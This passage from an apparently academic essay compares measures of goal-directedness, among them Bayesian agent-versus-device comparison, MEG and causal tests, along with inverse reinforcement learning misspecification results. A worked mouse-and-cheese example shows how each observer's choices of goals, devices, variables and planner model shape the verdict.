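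The reversed pair is a problem even if Kokotajlo is right. If reversing the signs takes 5 bits, simplicity favours the intended pair by only 32 to 1, and observing behaviour cannot change those odds. Kokotajlo objected that any theory can be negated twice, so this would defeat Occam's razor everywhere. But a physicist loses nothing by using a doubly negated law, because it predicts the same events. The reversed pair gives the mouse the opposite goal, so someone who wants to help the mouse needs to know which pair is right to decide whether to bring cheese or take it away.

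### What the measures assume about the planner

The measures of goal-directedness avoid the theorem by fixing everything about the planner in advance except one unknown number. Orseau and colleagues use an epsilon-greedy planner, and MEG uses a softmax planner. Neither family includes a planner that always goes left in the dark, so both measures count the mouse's habit as random error unless the observer makes it part of the goal.

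Suppose Orseau and colleagues' observer watches the mouse ten times in each of the four situations. The cheese goal predicts 30 of the 40 moves, so its likelihood is 1 in 41 × 847,660,528. The goal in the last column of the table, "cheese in the light, left in the dark", predicts all 40, so its likelihood is 1/41. The evidence favours the second goal by about 850 million to one, and a simplicity prior would offset this only if that goal's description were 30 bits longer than the description of "cheese". If the observer had assumed a planner that goes left in the dark, the cheese goal would have predicted every move.

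Under MEG, the mouse scores 0.13 for cheese if the four situations are equally common, and the maximum of 0.69 for a utility function that also rewards going left in the dark. Only the signed version of MEG distinguishes the cheese goal from its reverse, because it assumes that a system does better than chance at achieving its goal. That assumption excludes the reversed pair but still allows the greedy planner paired with a reward for doing what the mouse does. MacDermott and colleagues exclude this second pair by keeping the mouse's actions out of the target variables.

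If the observer only wants to predict the mouse, an incorrect split between planner and reward may do no harm. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate make the same point about copying an expert's behaviour, where the inferred reward only has to be useful. But the reward has to be right if the aim is to learn what the agent wants, and they think no realistic planner model will ever be entirely accurate.

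### How wrong planners distort rewards

How accurate the observer's model of the planner must be depends on the kind of error. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an observer who assumes perfect optimality has no guarantee if the system departs from it at all. An observer who assumes a softmax planner will infer a reward function with the right optimal policies as long as the system's most likely action in every situation is a best one, whatever its other errors. The mouse fails this condition only when the cheese is on the right in the dark. For the reward function to also rank all policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about the rationality parameter.

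The inferred reward function is more sensitive to other assumptions inside the planner. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. They prove that even a tiny mistake about how much the system discounts later rewards, or about how actions change the world, can put the inferred reward function at least 0.5 away from the true one, which means the two are nearly unrelated.

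Suppose, for example, that cheese is worth 1 to the mouse and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, but the observer thinks the factor is 0.98. The observer can add a reward of 980 for entering the nest and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. By the observer's calculation, the discounted penalty is 0.98 × 1,000 = 980, which cancels the reward, so the predicted behaviour doesn't change. At the mouse's real discount factor, however, the discounted penalty is 990, so each visit to the nest loses 10, ten times the value of the cheese.

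This is a worst case, and a simplicity prior would help here because it favours the reward function without the odd rewards. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the candidates still include the true one.

They also show that if a planner model's policy changes smoothly with the reward, the model cannot guarantee a good answer when the observed policy is slightly wrong. Under a softmax with β = 1, a mouse that values cheese at 0.001 and no cheese at −0.001 heads for the cheese 50.05% of the time, and a mouse with the opposite values does so 49.95% of the time. A small error in the observed policy can therefore reverse the inferred goal.

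Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too construct cases where a small error in the planner causes a large error in the reward, but they consider these cases contrived. They prove that the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the planner if the probabilities of actions depend on the reward in a sufficiently regular way.

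The researchers tested this in simulations and in a game where players land a spacecraft. Ten people played the game, often crashing because they misjudged gravity. The inferred reward became steadily more accurate as the researchers moved their model of the player from near-perfect play towards the way people really played.

In the landing game, though, the only unknown in the reward was the horizontal position of the landing pad. The researchers had ruled out in advance that players wanted to crash, or wanted to do whatever they did. Their proof also assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. The result is encouraging for an observer who already knows most of the goal, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

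Large systematic errors distort an observer's conclusions more. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness and over-optimism. An observer who treated these biases as random noise could reach worse conclusions than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. In one grid, a short-sighted agent went to a nearby reward because it couldn't see far enough ahead to notice a distant one, and the observer concluded that the agent didn't much prefer the distant reward. Assuming the right type of bias often gave much better results, even when the assumed strength was wrong.

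If the observer knows how a system plans, its planning errors can help reveal its goals. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic the same way under all four, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about the reward (0.004 nats out of a possible 1.39). Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if their reward function gave enough weight to speed, so their behaviour revealed more (0.70 nats).

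Estimating the rationality parameter, as MEG does, removes one source of error. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that if an observer has to fix the parameter in advance, slightly underestimating the agent's rationality is safer than overestimating it. But a softmax model can't represent a planner with a habit at any value of the parameter. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a learned reward can absorb the effects of beliefs and constraints when the model leaves out relevant parts of the situation. The mouse's apparent preference for going left in the dark could arise this way.

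### What a normative assumption adds

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumption* for a belief that observation alone can't supply about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. They infer that people share such assumptions, because people constantly judge one another irrational and often agree in these judgments.

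The statement "the mouse values cheese equally in the light and in the dark" excludes the reward for going left in the dark. Adding "it does better than chance at getting what it wants" leaves cheese as the obvious goal and means that the planner fails in the dark. Neither statement changes any prediction about the mouse's moves. In the discussion with Kokotajlo, Armstrong said that two bits of information would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but that others nearly as bad would replace them. He expected that an observer who kept excluding them would end up specifying the intended pair by hand.

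Some assumptions can rule out many pairs at once. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes attempts to learn the planner from data by assuming that a person has the same biases across many tasks. This assumption provides several examples of one planner working on different rewards, which the comparison with physics showed to be missing. The paper calls the assumption very strong, and its method also had to keep the learned planner close to optimal. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using tasks where the reward is already known. For example, an experimenter could assume that a starving mouse wants food in the dark as well as in the light, watch it go left anyway, and conclude that going left is an error, though this conclusion depends on the assumption being correct.

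Looking inside the system may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, from her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has the one hand that beats hers. Her choice fits both goals, though they are opposites. An observer who could read her decision procedure could see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But this requires a further assumption that a particular quantity in her brain represents her chance of winning.

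The competing planner-reward pairs lead to different predictions if an experimenter changes the planner but not the reward. If better night vision corrects the planner's errors, a mouse that wants cheese will start finding it in the dark, while one that wants to go left there will keep going left. For this test to work, the experimenter needs reason to believe that the treatment changed how the mouse plans but not what it wants.

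## The choices each measure fixes and leaves open

Even an observer who is certain how a mouse plans has to choose which goals, devices and variables to write down. An invented example shows how much these choices matter, even for simple behaviour. A mouse stands between two squares and can see which one holds the cheese. The cheese is on the left in five trials and on the right in five, and the mouse goes to it every time. The figures below come from applying the published formulas to these trials.

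### One mouse, three measures

The Bayesian comparison by Orseau and colleagues needs a list of goals and a list of devices. Suppose the goals are "cheese" and "avoid cheese", with equal weights. All ten moves fit the cheese goal, so its likelihood, averaged over every possible error rate, is 1/11. The goal of avoiding cheese has the same likelihood, because the average includes error rates near 1. The likelihood of the agent mixture is therefore 1/11.

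The device likelihood depends on what the devices react to. If they react to the side the cheese is on, the observer has to learn one habit per side. Each habit has likelihood 5!/6! = 1/6, so the pair has likelihood 1/36. If the devices ignore the cheese, the record is just five moves left and five right, with likelihood 5!5!/11! = 1/2772. If the observer writes down each move as "towards" or "away", the record is ten identical moves, and the likelihood is 1/11.

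| Goals | Devices | Agent likelihood | Device likelihood | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheese; avoid cheese | react to the cheese's side | 1/11 | 1/36 | 0.77 |
| cheese; avoid cheese | ignore the cheese | 1/11 | 1/2772 | 0.996 |
| cheese; avoid cheese | go towards or away | 1/11 | 1/11 | 0.50 |
| left; right | react to the cheese's side | 1/2772 | 1/36 | 0.01 |

The left-and-right goals have the same problem as the balloon goals in the gridworld, though they may look like an unfair choice. The wall-following triangle scored badly as an agent when balloons were the only goals on the list.

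More trials don't make these observers agree. After 100 trials with the same perfect record, the odds favour an agent by about 26 to 1 over devices that react to the side, and by about 10²⁹ to 1 over devices that ignore the cheese. The odds are still even between an agent and devices that go towards or away. For the observer who listed only "left" and "right", the odds against an agent were 77 to 1 at first and are now about 4 × 10²⁷ to 1.

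An observer who can't decide between the three device lists can give each a weight of one third. The probability that the mouse is an agent is then 0.70 after ten trials. With more trials it rises towards a limit of 0.75, because a third of the device weight belongs to a list that predicts this mouse exactly as well as the cheese goal does. If that list had weight w, the limit would be 1/(1 + w), so an observer who pools the lists has to choose w instead of choosing a list.

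The observer's choice of possible moves also affects the result. Suppose the observer adds "stay put", although the mouse never does it, and counts it as a way of avoiding cheese. The agent likelihood remains 1/11, but the devices' predictions now spread over three moves. The probability of an agent rises from 0.77 to 0.98 against devices that react to the side, and from 0.50 to 0.86 against devices that go towards or away.

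The prior mattered little in most of the gridworld experiments, but with only ten trials it can decide the result. With devices that react to the side, the evidence favours an agent by only 36 to 11, so an observer who initially gave an agent less than a 23% probability would still think the device more likely.

Changing the behaviour model to the usual definition of epsilon-greedy, under which no agent does worse than chance, leaves the agent mixture at exactly 1/11 and the probability of an agent at 0.77. But it breaks the tie between the two goals, and the record now favours "cheese" over "avoid cheese" by 2,047 to 1.

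MEG, the score from MacDermott and colleagues, doesn't require a list of devices. If the observer treats the ten trials as the mouse's policy, the score is 0.69 per decision for the target "gets the cheese". For the target "final position" it is 0, because the mouse ends up on each side half the time, and no preference between the sides predicts its moves better than a coin flip. Treating the record as the policy can overstate the score. A mouse that goes to the cheese only 90% of the time has a true score of 0.37, but it will go to the cheese in all ten trials about 35% of the time.

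Over ten decisions, a score of 0.69 adds up to odds of 1,024 to 1 for the cheese hypothesis over coin-flipping. The formula of Orseau and colleagues gives odds of only 93 to 1, lower by a factor of 11, because it has to predict the moves without being given the error rate in advance. MEG avoids this reduction because its rationality parameter is set afterwards, to the value that best fits the observed behaviour.

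These ten trials can't show whether the mouse passes the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, because the apparatus worked the same way throughout, even though the cheese changed sides. An experimenter could rebuild the apparatus so that the mouse gets the cheese by entering the opposite square. If the mouse learns to do so, its policy depends on how the apparatus works, as the test requires. To pass, the mouse must also stop adapting when its moves have no effect.

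A mouse that keeps running towards the visible cheese in the rebuilt apparatus isn't an agent by this test, even though it behaved the same way in the ten trials and so scores the same 0.77 and 0.69 on the other two measures. The result also depends on which variables the graph includes. If it includes where the cheese is and which way the mouse goes, but not whether the mouse gets the cheese, even a mouse that relearns doesn't count as an agent.

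All three measures give the same main result for a mouse that avoids the cheese ten times out of ten as for one that goes to it every time. The probability of an agent is 0.77 with devices that react to the side, the unsigned MEG is 0.69, and the causal graph has the same arrows if the mouse relearns. An observer who wants to know whether to bring cheese or remove it also needs, for example, the sign of the rationality parameter or which way the policy changed.

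### Who makes each choice

In the table, "supplied" means the observer makes the choice, "fixed" means the designers of the measure made it, and "absent" means the measure doesn't use it.

| Choice | Agent or device, by Bayes' rule | Causal test | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Supplied: which signals are inputs and outputs | Supplied: whether to include the process that made the system | Supplied: which variables are decisions |
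| Variables | Supplied | Supplied, with labels for the mechanisms | Supplied |
| Candidate goals | Supplied: a list | Absent: the algorithm picks utilities from the variables | Supplied: a utility function, a class of them, or target variables |
| Behaviour model | Fixed: a best action, except for random errors | Fixed: the best response to every change | Fixed: softmax with the best-fitting rationality parameter |
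| Rival explanation | Supplied: a list of devices | Absent | Fixed: a uniform guess |
| Priors | Fixed at one half each for agent and device; supplied within each list | Absent | Absent |
| Conditions of the test | Supplied | Fixed in theory, as every possible change to the mechanisms; supplied in practice | Supplied |

The observer always supplies the boundary and the variables. A definition can omit the boundary, but then it is hard to identify the agent. Kenton and colleagues discuss a definition by Flint (2020), which counts any part of the world as an optimising system if it predictably moves toward one of a few target states. The room containing the mouse and the cheese qualifies, because the mouse reliably ends up fed. Kenton and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't specify which part of such a system is the agent and which part is its environment.

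The behaviour model is the only choice that all three measures fix, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no amount of behaviour can settle it. Fixing it makes verdicts comparable because everyone who uses the measure makes the same assumption, but that assumption can still be wrong for a particular mouse. An observer who suspects this has to change the measure itself, not just its inputs.

An observer can still make a choice marked "absent" indirectly, through a choice in another row. MEG has no priors over goals, but leaving a utility function out of the class has the same effect as giving it a prior of zero. The causal test needs no list of goals, but it can only find a goal that one of the variables represents. MacDermott and colleagues treat MEG's utility function as a hypothesis about the system's mental state, which the observer adds to the causal model. In the mouse example, the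 causal test labels "gets the cheese" as the utility, whereas MEG attaches a separate function to that variable. An observer using MEG can therefore ask how much the mouse would value a half-eaten piece, as long as the outcome variable records how much cheese it got.

MacDermott and colleagues also prefer a continuous score to a yes-or-no answer, because Dennett thought of agency as a matter of degree. A yes-or-no answer has the advantage that small changes in the observer's choices often don't affect it, but when they do, they reverse it.

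### Reference frames

Abel and colleagues argue that any way of measuring agency would require choices like these. They start from a definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), which they divide into four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that checking each condition requires first making a commitment, and they call the four commitments a reference frame.

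Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice of boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, one observer of a learning program may count the whole neural network and its random number generator as the agent, while another counts only the last few layers and treats everything before them as part of the environment. Abel and colleagues also cite a result by Nan Jiang that important quantities, including the optimal policy, can depend on where the observer draws the boundary.

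Abel and colleagues illustrate the source of an action by contrasting a bird flapping its wings with a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball. The wall falls, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. They take the causal test as the formal version of this condition. Because the test's result depends on the variables, they conclude that the source of an action does too.

An observer needs to commit to a principle for dismissing some goals, because anything with an output can seem to have a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can appear to want 20°, and a rock can appear to want to convince everyone that it is a rock. The principle could be, for example, a preference for simple goals or for useful attributions.

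Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. The ten trials show adaptation if the mouse's changes of direction count, but not if only a change in the rule "go to the cheese" does. Observers who accept the changes of direction as evidence can use MEG or the Bayesian comparison on this record, but those who require a change in the rule need the causal test.

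Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of a frame, and a proof, to later work. They conclude both that every verdict requires choices, which is true of all three measures, and that the verdict changes when the choices do. They support the second claim only for some systems. For the source of action, for instance, they claim that two plausible sets of variables sometimes give different verdicts. A rock that rolled into a pipe by accident probably fails the causal test under any plausible set of variables, even though the observer still has to choose one.

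They also call the choices arbitrary, which is too strong for several of them. The ten trials are 77 times as probable if devices react to the cheese's side as they are if devices ignore it. The same trials are 252 times as probable under the two cheese goals as under "left" and "right". An observer can therefore treat these lists as hypotheses and use the record to choose between them. But the observer can't use the record to decide whether "go to the cheese" belongs on the list of devices or the list of goals, because the predicted moves are the same either way.

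The comparison with physics is helpful but incomplete. A passenger on a train and a person on the platform measure different speeds for the same ball, and each can calculate the other's figure from the speed of the train. Observers of the mouse can convert between priors in a similar way, because anyone who knows that the evidence favours an agent by 36 to 11 can combine that ratio with their own prior. But they need the original record to switch to other goals or devices, and they can switch to a different target variable only if someone recorded it.

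*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) discusses the same 2009 definition and objects to boundaries drawn by an observer. If a system needs an outside agent to separate it from its surroundings, that agent needs something else to do the same for it, and so on forever. A system that determined its own boundary would end the regress.

This isn't a serious problem, because in these measures the observer's boundary only specifies which object the question is about. Drawing it doesn't make the system an agent. A program could draw the boundary, and Orseau and colleagues describe their observer as mechanical. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* formalizes how a system initiates actions from within, so it doesn't offer another way to draw boundaries.

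### Whether a relative verdict can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard draw a more sceptical conclusion than Abel and colleagues. They argue that several attributions of goals can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context, so a score can't reveal an underlying property of the system. They compare such a score to any other observation that depends on the instrument, and add that researchers who probe for intentional behaviour "will of course find instances of it".

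That last remark applies only to an observer who picks the goal after seeing the behaviour, because such an observer can always find one that fits, as with the twitching creature. Researchers who make their choices in advance can get results at or near zero. With "left" and "right" as the goals, the probability of an agent was 0.01, and for the target "final position" MEG was 0. If the observer names the cheese as the goal beforehand, a mouse that moves at random has one chance in 1,024 of going to it ten times out of ten.

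Anyone can check a verdict once the choices are stated. Given the two cheese goals, devices that react to the side and equal priors, the probability that the system is an agent is 36/47. If two people get different answers from those inputs, at least one is wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard could accept this but reply that the calculation concerns how well a model fits, and that calling the result "goal-directedness" suggests something more.

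Dennett answers that nothing more is needed. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes his view that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though people can detect it only by using a certain strategy of prediction. A passage in *The intentional stance* about Nozick's Martians raises the worry that if they had no use for beliefs, being a believer would be only "in the eye of the beholder", the phrase in Rajcic and Søgaard's title. Dennett replied that the Martians would miss patterns that are really there.

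McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, describes a pattern as an objective feature of the data that becomes significant only when an observer singles it out. The ten trials fit this description well. The mouse moved to the cheese's side every time, whether the observer calls that a goal, a habit or a coincidence. But an observer who recorded only the moves, five left and five right in some irregular order, could not have noticed the match.

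According to *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), Dennett's test for telling real patterns from spurious ones was whether the data can be compressed, and the practice of data scientists undermines the traditional justification for that test. The mouse example shows a simpler problem, which is that whether the moves are compressible depends on what else the observer recorded. Ten irregular moves take about ten bits to write down, but an observer who already has a list of where the cheese was can just write "always towards the cheese". The test therefore can't be used to choose the variables unless the observer has already settled what counts as given.

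The two sides differ less in practice than their stated positions suggest. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to using the measures as heuristics if researchers state the assumptions prominently and use the measures only where those assumptions are appropriate. They would rather simulate systems in realistic environments and watch for features such as persistence, which they think researchers can do without attributing mental states. This would produce better data, but researchers would still have to make choices. For example, to find that a simulated mouse is persistent, they would have to specify what it persists in pursuing and how many failed attempts are enough. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge the objection that the real population changes, so a simulation that matches today's uses of AI may not match later ones.

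Another proposal is to look inside the system. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from behaviour is circular, because it makes behaviour the mark of agency, and that very different processes can produce the same performance. MacDermott and colleagues also suggest that reverse-engineering a neural network might reveal which variables it is directed towards. Looking inside the mouse might show whether it has one habit for each side or a single rule about cheese, which the ten trials can't establish.

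But researchers who look inside a system still have to decide what to look for. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a study by El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) of mice whose brain activity tracked their progress through a task rather than representing one goal. A researcher who looked only for a stored representation of the goal might conclude that these mice had no goal. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* acknowledges that the boundary between a system and its surroundings can be fuzzy, especially when one information-processing system operates inside another.

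### What agreement across choices would show

If no single set of choices is right, an observer could try many and trust the verdicts that stay the same. But counting how many sets support each verdict doesn't help. In the example, two of the four sets of lists clearly favour an agent. Adding ten trivially different lists of devices that ignore the cheese would raise that to 12 of 14 without adding any evidence about the mouse.

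Some agreement is also guaranteed in advance, because MEG stays the same when the observer rescales the utilities and never falls when the observer adds target variables. A score that stays high after these changes therefore provides no new information about the system. Agreement is more informative when the alternative choice could easily have reversed the conclusion, as replacing the cheese goals with "left" and "right" did.

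The observers in the example agree much more about what the mouse will do than about what it is. The table shows how likely each observer thinks the mouse is to go to the cheese on an ordinary eleventh trial, and on a trial where the cheese is behind the mouse and it can go left, right or back. A device that reacts to the side the cheese is on has no habit for this new situation, so each move has a probability of one third.

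| Goals and devices | Probability of an agent | Goes to the cheese on an ordinary trial | Goes to the cheese behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese goals; devices that react to the side | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Cheese goals; devices that ignore the cheese | 0.996 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Cheese goals; devices that go towards or away | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Left and right; devices that react to the side | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.33 |

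On an ordinary trial, all four observers' predictions lie between 0.85 and 0.92, although their probabilities of an agent run from 0.01 to 0.996. When the cheese is moved behind the mouse, the observer who listed only "left" and "right" predicts differently from the others. That disagreement was therefore partly about how the mouse would behave, and a few more trials could resolve it. The observers whose probabilities of an agent are 0.996 and 0.50 still make almost the same prediction. They disagree about whether a rule for going to the cheese should count as a device, which putting the cheese in new places won't settle.

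Observers can also agree because they all left out the same thing. Suppose the experimenter always put the cheese down with the hand nearer to that square and left the hand there, and the mouse was following the hand. Every set of lists with a cheese goal would then fit the ten trials equally well, MEG for getting the cheese would still be 0.69, and none of these observers would have a reason to suspect a mistake. New trials with the hand resting beside the empty square would reveal the mistake, but trying more goals, devices and priors on the same record would not.
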